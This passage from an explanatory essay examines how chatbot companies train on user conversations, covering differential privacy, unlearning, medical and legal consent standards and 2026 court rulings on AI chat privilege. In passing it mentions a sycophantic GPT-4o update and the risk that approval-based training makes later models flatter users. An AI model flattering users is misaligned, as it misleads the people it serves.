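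The noise also makes the model worse. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, which it described as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. It has one billion weights, while the models behind the leading chatbots are probably hundreds of times larger. It was trained with $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and $\delta$ of about $10^{-10}$. Google found no memorised text in its tests, but it also found that the model performed about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, VaultGemma scored about 11%, while Google's ordinary model of the same size scored about 40%.

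VaultGemma's guarantee also applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, rather than to each person. If Marta discusses Tomas in 20 such sequences, the guarantee for all of them together weakens to $\varepsilon = 40$, which is meaningless. To protect her properly, a company would have to limit the combined influence of everything she has typed. Google has done this for phone keyboards. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 20 models that predict a user's next word, all trained with guarantees of this kind, though these models are tiny compared with a chatbot.

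Differential privacy may hurt a model's performance less if a company pretrains the model on public text and uses differential privacy only when fine-tuning on conversations. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021), Yu, Naik and colleagues fine-tuned a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 87.8% with $\varepsilon = 6.7$ and 90.2% without a privacy guarantee. That is a small loss, but the guarantee is fairly weak and the task is much simpler than answering Marta's questions.

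### Withdrawing before and after training

If Marta changes her mind, her options depend mostly on timing. If she deletes the chat the next day, the company will probably remove it before anyone puts it in a dataset. If she waits, she may be unable to delete a de-identified copy, and OpenAI's training switch won't exclude old chats. Once a training run has used the chat, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers to remove it from the model.

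Her influence can also outlast the model she knows about. If the company used her thanks to train a reward model, it may use that reward model to train several chatbots, then use their replies as training examples for later chatbots. Deleting her original message does not change any of the models already trained this way.

Users also can't easily check what happened to their data. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) describes the case of Thom, a mathematician who was surprised that an OpenAI model called Astra had approached a problem the same way he and a collaborator had, when most researchers favoured a different method. Thom had switched off training on 29 June, but the setting doesn't cover earlier chats, and users can't audit it. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Thom doesn't claim to have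 proof, and a person and a model can reach the same idea independently. He has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a model already trained on it. Ideally, the result would be indistinguishable from a model that was never trained on that data.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, prepare for withdrawals before training. They split the training data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. When someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model that used that person's data. This works well for simple classifiers. But each of 20 chatbot models would learn from only a twentieth of the data, and would probably be much worse than one model trained on all of it.

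The methods for large language models are rougher. Most adjust the finished model's weights to make the unwanted text less likely, roughly the reverse of training. The model then stops producing the text, but the information may still be in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained the models on some of them. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts, which they couldn't have deduced from the ones they were shown.

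Removed data can also come back by accident. Companies often round off a model's weights (quantization) to make it cheaper to run. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested methods designed to remove data without damaging the model's other abilities. The models retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average before rounding, but 83% after heavy rounding. These methods change the weights only slightly, so rounding can undo most of the change.

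Even with better unlearning methods, the company would have to find Marta's chat before it could unlearn it, and it has deliberately cut the link between the chat and her account. That makes her harder to identify, but it also makes it harder for her to withdraw. OpenAI had the same problem when it could not match the 53 images to their owners.

### What retraining would take

The only sure way to remove the chat is to delete it from the dataset and retrain the model from scratch. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $62 million, and 16,000 chips would need about 80 days. The newest models probably cost much more, and no company would retrain a model each time a user withdrew.

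Removing a chat's influence takes much less computation if the chat was used only in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, because the company can go back to a saved copy of the pretrained model and repeat the later stages without the chat. Companies can also handle withdrawals in batches. They train new models several times a year anyway, so before each run they could remove the chats of everyone who has withdrawn, then retire the older models on a fixed date.

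To do that, a company would have to keep a record of which user wrote each chat until training begins, perhaps as a code stored separately from the text. That record could leak, or a court could demand it. Marta would have to accept a somewhat higher risk of being identified to be able to withdraw.

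## Would the permission pass as informed consent in medicine?

If a hospital researcher wanted to study Marta's blood test and her brother's diagnosis, the hospital couldn't treat a setting she had never noticed as consent. But it might not need her consent at all, because medicine's strict consent rules have broad exceptions. A fair comparison with a chatbot's training setting has to include both the rules and the exceptions.

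### Treatment and research

In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and their judgment listed conditions for research on people. *The Nuremberg Code* puts voluntary consent first and calls it "absolutely essential". The person must agree without force, fraud, deceit or duress, and must first know the nature, duration and purpose of the experiment. Nobody forces Marta to leave the training setting on, but her permission fails the Code's test because she doesn't know there is anything to agree to.

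The judges had atrocities in mind, but researchers also needed rules for ordinary studies. In 1974, the US Congress created a commission to work out the principles. The commission's *Belmont Report* (1979) separates practice, which aims solely to help a particular patient, from research, which aims to produce general knowledge. The chatbot's explanation of Marta's ferritin level resembles practice. Training is closer to research, because it mainly benefits people who use a later model. Marta hasn't agreed to training by asking her question, just as a patient hasn't joined a study by agreeing to a blood test.

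The commission thought that volunteers might want more information than patients do, because they take on risks that their own care doesn't require. It proposed a standard of "the reasonable volunteer". Chatbot companies tend to do the opposite, putting a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes next to the answer and leaving the details of training to help pages.

Belmont also makes researchers responsible for checking that volunteers have understood, sometimes with a written or oral test. Neither ChatGPT's training setting nor the pop-up that Anthropic showed Claude users in 2025 includes such a check, so both fail this requirement. Both pass on voluntariness, because Belmont rules out threats and excessive or improper offers, and users at either company can refuse training and keep using the chatbot.

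### What a doctor has to disclose

Courts have settled how much doctors must tell patients about ordinary treatment. Jerry Canterbury was 19 when a surgeon operated on his back without mentioning a risk of paralysis of about 1%, and he was partly paralysed afterwards. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected doctors' customs as the standard for disclosure and asked instead what a reasonable patient would want to know. In *Crain v. Allison*, a later Washington court said a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it.

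The UK Supreme Court went further in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't mention the risk, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would care about it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

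A reasonable person in Marta's position would probably care that a contractor might read about her brother's illness. Marta herself told the chatbot that Tomas was keeping the illness from their parents, so the company has written evidence that secrecy matters to her. ChatGPT's setting fails both parts of the test because she would have to go looking to learn either thing. Claude's pop-up is harder to judge because it did present people with the choice, and whether it passes depends on how much a company may leave to a linked page.

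Three other points in the judgment bear on the training setting.

The doctor stayed silent about the risk because she believed most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The court didn't accept this as a reason to withhold the information. Some defences of opt-out similarly argue that too many people would refuse if companies asked first. That may be true, and it may be a real drawback, but in medicine an expected refusal is a reason to tell people.

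The court also held that a doctor doesn't meet the duty to explain by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely asking for a signature. Four pages of frequently asked questions and an "Accept" button would therefore do little to show that an AI company had met the same duty.

On the other hand, under *Montgomery*, a patient who "makes it clear" that she doesn't want to discuss risks may be spared the discussion, which seems to support Chomanski and Lauwaert's argument that users have a right not to know. A user who sees a notice about training and closes it might meet that condition, but a user who has never seen the notice hasn't declined anything.

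### Authorising something and satisfying the rules

Hospitals collect many signatures even though a signature isn't consent. The standard explanation comes from Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), which argues that people use "informed consent" in two senses. In the first, called autonomous authorisation, a person intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without being controlled by others. In the second, a person gives whatever permission an institution's rules count as valid.

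A patient who signs a form she hasn't understood has satisfied the hospital's consent rules without authorising the operation. Conversely, a mature 15-year-old may understand and authorise an operation that the law says only a parent can approve.

Marta's training setting gives the company permission in the institutional sense, under rules the company wrote. It can't be autonomous authorisation, because nobody can intentionally authorise something by leaving on a switch they don't know exists. A user who read Claude's pop-up and deliberately left the switch on did authorise training, though perhaps without understanding it well. The company's records don't distinguish that user from one who pressed "Accept" to get back to work.

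Faden and Beauchamp thought institutions needed the second sense, because a hospital can't look into each patient's mind and has to rely on a procedure. They argued that we should judge the procedure by how often it produces real authorisation.

### The Common Rule, part by part

The US government's regulation on human research, known as the Common Rule, sets out the most detailed procedure that fits stored conversations (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*). It covers research that federal agencies conduct, fund or otherwise regulate, so it generally doesn't cover a company training a chatbot with its own money. Even if a federal agency were involved, the rule would apply only to work "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Meta's published experiment with hearts seems to fit that description, but routine training for a product release might not. The discussion below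 therefore uses the rule only as a benchmark.

| What the Common Rule requires | ChatGPT's setting | Claude's 2025 pop-up |
|---|---|---|
| Consent before the research starts | Fail: training is on from the first chat | Unclear: it asked first, but with the switch already on |
| Key reasons for and against, at the start | Fail: the label gives only a reason for | Fail: the label gives only a reason for |
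| No penalty for refusing | Pass | Pass |
| Freedom to stop at any time | Unclear: new chats stay out, older ones may not | Pass for future training |
| A refusal that stands | Fail: a rating reopens the chat | Fail: a rating or safety flag reopens the chat |

Since 2019, researchers have had to begin consent forms with key information, a short, focused account of why someone might or might not want to take part. The rule responds to a problem that app users will recognise. In 2013, SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department on research, complained that consent forms carried statements of little or no value, such as one telling people that their only alternative was not to take part, and that the extra length could make consent less effective. For Marta, the key information could take three sentences: training may improve later models, people may read her chat, and the company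 can't take it back out of a finished model.

The rule also forbids consent forms that release researchers from liability for negligence. Anthropic had users accept its general terms and confirm their choice about training with the same button. If those terms limit the company's liability, as consumer terms often do, combining the two would be a problem in a hospital.

Withdrawal works more similarly in medical research and AI training than it seems. A research volunteer can leave at any time without penalty, but US guidance lets researchers keep analysing the data they collected before the person left. Researchers can't undo what they learned from a patient's results, just as developers can't easily remove the influence of Marta's chat from a finished model. The hospital's advantage is that it must explain the consequences of withdrawing, where relevant, before anyone signs.

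### Permission for uses nobody can name yet

Companies often can't say what they will do with a chat in two years. The Common Rule has an answer to this, called broad consent, which lets people agree to the storage and later study of identifiable information or samples without hearing about each project. In return, researchers have to tell them:

- the risks, the benefits and how far their records will stay confidential
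- what kinds of research might happen, in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect them
- what information is involved, who might receive it and how long they might keep it
- that nobody will inform them of particular studies, and that they might have refused some of these

The two companies cover much of this somewhere in their help pages. For example, Anthropic gives a storage period of up to five years. They describe the uses less well. A reasonable person who reads "Improve the model" might expect better explanations of ferritin, but not a companion chatbot designed to keep people talking. Neither company's label warns users that they might object to some of the uses, which is probably the item on the list a company would least want to include. Both screens fail as broad consent, though a company could fix most of the faults by rewriting a page.

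Medicine's rule on refusals would be harder to adopt. If a person declines broad consent, an ethics committee can't later waive consent for research on that person's identifiable information. But if a user has refused to allow training, a thumbs up overrides that refusal.

### When medicine doesn't ask

Medicine looks much stricter than the chatbot companies so far, but the Common Rule has an exception for existing records. A researcher can study them without consent if they record the information so that nobody can readily identify the people in it, don't contact those people and don't try to re-identify them. If the rule applied and OpenAI's filters worked perfectly, a researcher could include Marta's chat in a study without asking her.

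The answer then depends on how "readily" is interpreted. Tomas's secret would still identify the family to their parents. The rule partly addresses this problem by requiring agencies to re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years, with advice from experts in re-identification. Agencies now have to consider language models that can search the web, which could make people easier to identify.

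If the information is identifiable, an ethics committee can still waive consent, but only if it finds and documents that all of these conditions hold.

1. *The research involves no more than minimal risk*, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or routine examinations. **Unclear.** A spelling question surely passes. A relative's genetic disorder may not.
2. *Researchers couldn't practicably do the work without the waiver.* **Fail.** Companies can reach every account holder through the product itself, and Anthropic did so in 2025.
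3. *They couldn't practicably do it with information that doesn't identify people.* **Unclear**, because the identifying details are often the useful ones.
4. *The waiver won't adversely affect people's rights and welfare.* **Unclear**, because it depends on whether people have a right to refuse this use in the first place.
5. *People receive relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.* **Fail.** Once a company has cut the link between Marta and her chat, it can't tell her that it used it.

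A company might reply to the second point that asking is easy but useless, because too few people would say yes. The Belmont Report addresses a similar problem in studies that conceal part of their design. It requires researchers to distinguish disclosure that would ruin the research from disclosure that would merely inconvenience them. No company has published evidence that asking first would ruin training.

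The committee that can waive consent for research on identifiable medical records is as important as the conditions for a waiver. It has at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution, and members with a conflict of interest can't take part in a review. Its independent judgment replaces the patient's consent. A chatbot company that trains on conversations by default makes that judgment about its own product.

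### How well medical consent works

Medicine often falls short of its own standard for informed consent. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam et al., 2015) pooled 103 studies of people who had agreed to join trials. About 76% understood that they could withdraw at any time, and 75% understood that taking part was voluntary. Only 67% understood the risks and side effects, and 52% understood that chance would decide which treatment they got. When asked, 55% could name at least one risk. Understanding did not improve over the 30 years the studies covered.

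More recent work shows no better understanding. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies and found that most patients understood they could refuse or leave, but few understood placebos, randomisation or risks. The averages in both reviews are rough because the studies asked different questions of very different patients. Still, it would be unfair to demand that every chatbot user understand reward models when about half of trial participants don't understand randomisation.

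In Tam and colleagues' review, about 38% of participants showed signs of the "therapeutic misconception", the belief that a trial is treatment designed around their own needs. The setting "Improve the model for everyone" could lead users to make a similar mistake. Marta might leave it on because she thinks it will help the chatbot remember her iron levels, which a different setting controls.

A company can cite these failures to argue that its own pop-up is no scandal, since even signed forms and trained nurses achieve so little. But the failures also support the opposite conclusion, that weak understanding is more dangerous where consent is the only safeguard. In a trial, a committee has judged the risks reasonable, which still protects a participant who misunderstands them.

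### care.data

England has tried an arrangement for medical records close to the one chatbot companies use for conversations. In January 2014, the National Health Service began sending some 26 million households a leaflet about a programme called care.data. Data from family doctors' records would go into a central database, for research and planning among other uses, unless patients objected.

The leaflet had no opt-out form, so patients had to contact their doctor. In a BBC poll that February, fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving it. Newspapers then reported that an NHS body had supplied hospital data on 47 million patients to a society of actuaries, who study risk for insurers. The NHS paused the programme within weeks. The agency responsible for the data later admitted that it had failed to act on as many as 700,000 objections to wider sharing. The government abandoned the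 programme in 2016.

Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015) argue in *The social licence for research* that the programme lacked a social licence, even though it had a legal basis, a public purpose and an opt-out. People give their doctors information on the understanding that the doctor will use it for their care, and a statute that permits other uses doesn't change that expectation. Marta has less settled expectations of a chatbot than of a doctor, but she would have a similar complaint if her result turned up somewhere she had never imagined.

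Opt-out can work for health data. Since 2018, England has had a national opt-out from the use of confidential patient information for research and planning, and the great majority of patients haven't used it. But researchers who want identifiable records without consent also have to apply for approval, and an independent advisory group examines their reasons. By contrast, care.data asked people to trust an institution without knowing who its customers were, and then lost some of the refusals.

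### Does the comparison with medicine hold?

A surgeon who operates without consent commits battery. *Montgomery* ties the need for consent to treatment that interferes with "bodily integrity", and training on chats doesn't touch Marta's body. This is a serious objection to applying the rules for surgery, but a weaker one to applying the rules for medical records, since using records doesn't touch anyone's body either.

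In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue that consent waives particular norms, such as those against cutting, touching or breaking a confidence. To compare medical treatment with AI training, we should therefore ask which norm each would breach without consent. A patient who consents to surgery waives a norm against injury. Marta would be waiving something narrower, such as an expectation that the company will use her words only to answer her. Nobody needs consent where no norm applies, which may be the case for her spelling questions.

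They also reject the demand for fully explicit and specific consent. They require that the communication work, meaning that the other person can follow it and judge whether to believe it. On this view, a short, honest pop-up could be enough, and a 40-page policy could be too much. ChatGPT's setting still fails for someone who has never seen it, because no communication took place.

The other objection is that the risk to each person is small, which is probably true. If training seriously embarrassed one user in a million, Marta would have little reason to worry. But a service with 500 million users would embarrass 500 people, and the company, unlike Marta, decides for all of them. *Montgomery* also warns against reducing a risk's significance to percentages. A tiny chance that her parents recognise the family in a leaked chat may matter more to Marta than a larger chance that strangers learn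 her iron level.

Low risk to individuals is a good argument for relying less on consent and more on oversight, as medicine does with records, but that argument doesn't cover the effects of sycophancy on later users. Under the Common Rule, ethics committees should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. If training on approval makes a later model flatter Tomas, a hospital's ethics committee would regard that as someone else's responsibility.

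The Belmont Report also warns against choosing research subjects for their "easy availability" or weak bargaining position, a concern that companies rarely discuss. Chatbot companies train by default on the chats of consumers, who can't negotiate, but not on those of business customers, who can.

### Experiments on users

Training uses records of what Marta has already said, but when a company randomly assigns her to a new version of the chatbot to see how she reacts, it is doing something to her. Medicine distinguishes between the two. The Common Rule counts "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research as interventions, alongside physical procedures such as drawing blood.

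The best-known dispute about this concerns a Facebook experiment. For one week in January 2012, researchers altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. They hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another, and compared each with a control group. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words and fewer negative ones.

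The effect was tiny, but the study drew a strong reaction. The paper stated that users had agreed to Facebook's data policy when they joined, "constituting informed consent for this research". The policy didn't mention research at the time of the experiment, and Facebook added the word a few months later. Two of the researchers had worked on the study at Cornell University, which decided that its ethics board didn't need to review it because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

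Accepting a general policy wasn't informed consent by medical standards. The Common Rule exempts "benign behavioral interventions", such as online games and puzzles, but only if adults agree beforehand and, if the study involves deception, agree to being misled. Facebook's users had agreed to neither. A committee might have waived consent if it judged the risk minimal, and the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and several colleagues argued in *Nature* that the study could have gone ahead ethically with less than full consent. With a committee's review, outsiders wouldn't have had to rely on Facebook's own assessment of the risk.

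Meyer also makes a broader argument for testing. People object when a company compares two versions of something, even when they would accept either version being imposed on everyone. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in a series of experiments with several thousand participants. If tests become too burdensome, companies may release changes without them, exposing all users to any faults at once. The sycophantic GPT-4o update supports part of this argument. OpenAI's small test missed the problem, and the general release exposed far more people to it than the test had.

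But the argument assumes that both versions are unobjectionable. Doctors who run trials rely on a similar idea, equipoise, which allows them to assign patients at random only while experts are uncertain which treatment is better. A comparison of two button colours easily meets that condition. Facebook's researchers, by contrast, were testing whether they could make people's moods worse. Meta's heart experiment is somewhere between the two, since the company gave a version that scored worse on helpfulness and safety to users who might have come for help with a relationship.

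Asking every user to approve every test would be pointless and would teach people to click without reading. A sensible rule would depend on how a test is likely to affect the person. Companies could test speed, layout and most changes in wording under a general notice. Tests that change how a chatbot responds to someone's illness, family quarrel or suicidal thoughts should need prior agreement, or review by people who don't work on the product. Companies could still keep secret which version a person gets. The Belmont Report allows researchers to invite people into a study while telling them that some features will stay hidden until it ends, provided that the undisclosed risks are minimal.

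US regulation is unlikely to supply this line soon. The Belmont commission declined to make policy on "social experimentation" and left it to a successor body. The US health department says in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* that it is considering wider exemptions from the Common Rule for certain low-risk research. Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science site Hayadan, points out that this is a statement of intent and doesn't include the full text of the new exemptions.

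Marta's training switch controls what the company does with her words afterwards, not which version of the chatbot answers her. If she asks next month how to talk to Tomas, she could be part of an experiment even if she has opted out of training.

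## What do lawyers' duties of confidence require?

Suppose Marta worries that a life insurer will charge her more because of Tomas's haemochromatosis, and she asks a lawyer about it instead of a chatbot. She has to tell the lawyer everything relevant, including what Tomas has kept from their parents. The lawyer could profit from what she says, perhaps by using it to help another client, and Marta would probably never find out. Legal ethics has detailed rules for advisers who learn secrets in order to help and could also gain from them. A chatbot company is in a similar position, although it hasn't promised what a lawyer promises.

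### Revealing a secret and learning from it

Nearly every US state has adopted some form of the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.6 forbids lawyers from revealing information relating to a client's case unless the client gives informed consent, the work itself implies permission, or a listed exception applies, such as preventing someone's death. The rule applies whatever the information's source or subject, so the lawyer would have to keep Tomas's diagnosis secret too.

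Rule 1.0(e) defines informed consent as agreement to a proposed course of conduct after the lawyer has given adequate information and explanation about its material risks and the reasonably available alternatives. The official comment adds that a lawyer generally may not assume consent from a client's silence. A company that trains on conversations by default does assume consent from silence. The comment does allow a lawyer to infer consent from the conduct of someone who already has adequate information, so a user who read a clear notice and kept using the service might count as consenting.

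Under Rule 1.8(b), a lawyer may not use a client's information to the client's disadvantage without informed consent, even if nobody else learns it. In the ABA's example, a lawyer who learns that a client plans to buy several plots of land may not buy one of them in competition with the client. But a lawyer who learns, while working for one client, how a government agency interprets a trade law may use that knowledge to help other clients. Lawyers also get better with practice, and nobody thinks they need their past clients' permission for that.

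This is probably the best argument that legal ethics offers AI companies. If a lawyer may learn from Marta's case how insurers treat inherited disorders, it's not obvious why a chatbot company shouldn't train a model on her chat to answer such questions better. But the lawyer can use that knowledge while keeping Marta's details confidential. The model might learn her details along with the general knowledge, and its developers can't reliably separate the two.

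Removing Marta's name wouldn't be enough to meet a lawyer's duty of confidence. The comments on Rule 1.6 let lawyers discuss a case as a hypothetical only if there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener could work out the client's identity or the situation. Her parents could work out both from the bare facts.

### Opinion 512

In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Its main concern about confidentiality was "self-learning" tools, which developers improve using what people type into them. If a lawyer enters one client's facts into such a tool, it might later reproduce them for a lawyer on another case, who could reveal them to a different client or in a court filing. The committee thought this could happen even with a tool that only one firm uses.

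It concluded that a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting information about the case into a self-learning tool. A lawyer who uses the tool only to generate ideas, without entering any client information, doesn't need consent.

The lawyer has to give the client their best judgment about why they want to use the tool, and explain how it would benefit the client's case. The lawyer also has to explain what kinds of information the tool would receive, how likely later users are to get access to that information, and how others might use it against the client. Standard wording in an engagement letter, the contract a client signs when hiring a lawyer, isn't enough. Clients often sign the letter before anyone knows which facts will matter, so they can't learn from a general sentence permitting "the use of AI" which of their secrets would go into the tool or who might see them.

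The committee also expects lawyers to read a tool's terms and privacy policy, or to consult someone who has. This takes substantial work for consumer chatbots, as the Stanford team found when it reviewed 28 documents.

ABA opinions are advisory, and other bodies give different guidance. In November 2024, the North Carolina State Bar adopted an opinion that lets lawyers enter client information into an outside company's AI program if they are satisfied that it is secure enough. The opinion also tells lawyers generally to keep client-specific information out of publicly available tools. This approach relies more on the lawyer's checks than on the client's consent. Guidance for judges in England and Wales is stricter, telling them to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the whole world.

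### The training notice, line by line

The ABA wrote Opinion 512 for lawyers, not AI companies, but its list shows what a careful adviser would tell someone before her information went into a training set. The table adds the alternatives from Rule 1.0(e) to that list and compares the result with what OpenAI and Anthropic tell consumers.

| What a lawyer would have to explain | What the chatbot user gets |
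|---|---|
| Why the information should go into the tool | A general purpose: better models. Anthropic's 2025 announcement also mentioned coding, reasoning and detecting harmful content |
| What kinds of information it would receive | Lists of types, such as text, images and files, in help pages |
| How others might use it against her | Nothing in either label. OpenAI's help pages advise against entering sensitive information |
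| How likely later users are to see it | No estimate in either label. OpenAI says its models don't hold copies of their training text |
| How it would help with her own problem | Nothing. Both labels describe a benefit to the model |
| What else she could do | Turn training off and keep using the chatbot, or use a temporary or incognito chat |

ChatGPT's default fails at the outset because it treats silence as consent. Anthropic did better with Claude's pop-up, which at least showed users the choice.

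Neither company could easily fix the row about Marta's own problem by rewriting a page. Training on her chat doesn't help answer the question she has just asked, and she would get a better model in a year's time anyway. A lawyer giving honest advice would probably tell her to turn the setting off unless she wanted to help other people. The company can't give her disinterested advice because it gains if she agrees.

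### Two rulings on the same day

A lawyer's ethical duty of confidentiality is separate from the rules that keep evidence out of court. Attorney-client privilege stops a court from forcing a lawyer or client to disclose their confidential communications about legal advice. Work product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit, such as notes on strategy. In 2026, US judges began to decide whether either protection covers chats with an AI, and whether people lose it by accepting terms that permit training.

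Bradley Heppner, a finance executive, learned that federal prosecutors were investigating him for fraud. He had lawyers, but he used Claude on his own initiative to work through possible defences. FBI agents later searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Heppner argued that the documents were privileged, partly because he had made them in order to talk to his lawyers and had later shared them with those lawyers.

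Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected Heppner's chats with Claude. He announced the decision on 10 February and published his reasons a week later. Claude isn't a lawyer, which Rakoff considered enough to defeat the claim of attorney-client privilege. He also found that the chats weren't confidential. Under Anthropic's privacy policy, to which users "consent", the company collected inputs and outputs, used them to train Claude, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. The documents weren't work product because Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked for them and they didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy. The result might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, because Claude could then arguably have counted as their agent.

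The ruling's reasoning about training is weaker than it first appears. Rakoff quoted Anthropic's February 2025 policy, from a time when the company was still telling consumers that it wouldn't train on their chats by default. He didn't discuss which setting Heppner had chosen or whether Anthropic had trained on any of the chats. Training was only one of several practices that counted against confidentiality, so the ruling doesn't show that training terms alone would defeat confidentiality.

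In Lawfare, Curl and Kshirsagar think the judge reached the right result but shouldn't have based a defendant's rights on a company's terms of service. They ask what the ruling would mean for a defendant who used an AI translator. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling, comparing a chatbot to someone the user talks to.

Also on 10 February, a court in Michigan reached a different result. Sohyon Warner was suing a former employer without a lawyer, and the defendants demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the demand because it came too late and the material wasn't relevant. He also held that Warner's chats were work product and that she hadn't given up that protection by using ChatGPT, describing chatbots as "tools, not persons". People lose work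 product protection only by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way that makes an opponent likely to get it.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. A person generally loses attorney-client privilege by sharing the communication with any outsider, while work product stays protected after most disclosures. Warner also represented herself, so there was no separate lawyer whose thinking the work-product rule had to protect. Patti didn't decide whether attorney-client privilege applied or discuss training terms. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* predicted that the next main dispute over work product would be about AI companies' disclaimers of confidentiality.

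### What judges have made of training terms

A Colorado court faced that question seven weeks later. Archie Morgan, also without a lawyer, was suing a former employer for discrimination, and the company wanted to know which AI tool he was using. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026), the magistrate judge accepted that popular chatbots collect users' data for training, but held that this doesn't "automatically waive protections". The judge reasoned that nearly all electronic communication passes through a company's systems, and that people don't give up all privacy by having a Gmail account. Citing the Stanford study of chatbot policies, the judge added that chatbots foster trust and invite people to disclose sensitive information.

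But Dominguez Braswell treated the employer's confidential documents differently. The order bars both sides from putting them into any AI tool unless the contract forbids the provider to store or use inputs for training, limits its disclosures to third parties and lets the user delete the material. The judge acknowledged that this would rule out most free and cheap tools and be harder on people without lawyers. Morgan also had to name any tool he had already used for such documents.

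So Morgan kept the protection for his own strategy despite the training terms, but the terms did stop him from sharing the other side's secrets. This distinction is sensible because a person's freedom to risk his own information doesn't entitle him to risk someone else's. Marta's chat contains both kinds of information, as many personal conversations do.

Two state courts followed in June. In New York, the plaintiffs in a business dispute subpoenaed OpenAI for the ChatGPT prompts and outputs of John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer. Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, found the reasoning in *Morgan* persuasive and cancelled the subpoena, but warned Recchio about his use of AI in the case. In Texas, Judge Grant Dorfman privately read the ChatGPT conversations of a non-lawyer on the plaintiff's side and held that they could qualify as work product, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas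 Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The plaintiff still had to reveal which of the other side's documents had been entered into ChatGPT, as Kelly, Pencook and colleagues (2026) note in *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats*.

Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes an emerging split over whether using a public chatbot waives work product protection. All five rulings come from trial courts, whose decisions don't bind other judges. Appeals may take a while, because a party in federal court usually can't appeal a privilege decision until there is a final judgment. Heppner's jury trial was in April 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. Heppner*. The consequences of breaking an order like the one in *Morgan* are also unclear. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI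 Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* lists sanctions and loss of protection among the possibilities.

None of the favourable rulings would protect Marta's original chat. She wasn't preparing for a lawsuit when she asked about ferritin, so the chat isn't work product. If she later sued her insurer, its lawyers could ask for it.

Marta's acceptance of the terms could also have different legal effects in different settings. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who pointed to a chatbot's privacy policy wouldn't have her informed consent. In *Heppner*, the same kind of policy was enough to show that a user had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Courts take this approach because they read privileges narrowly to avoid losing evidence, but someone who clicks "Accept" may therefore give up more confidentiality than the training switch suggests.

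### A privilege for AI conversations

In 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to keep its chat logs, its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the law might need something like an "AI privilege". He compared talking to a chatbot with talking to a doctor or a lawyer.

The best precedent for a chatbot privilege is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for conversations with psychotherapists because patients won't speak frankly if a court might later hear what they said. Many people, including some who can't afford a therapist, now tell chatbots the sort of thing they would tell one. With a privilege, they also wouldn't need to know the difference between work product and a private worry.

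In an essay that Rakoff quotes, the legal scholar Ira Robbins objects that recognised privileges depend on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and faces discipline for breaking them. The argument from therapy is also weaker for chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people already confide in them without a privilege. Courts would also lose evidence. Heppner's chats might have helped show what he knew. The news publishers suing OpenAI needed users' logs to see how ChatGPT used their articles, so a broad privilege could protect OpenAI as well as its users.

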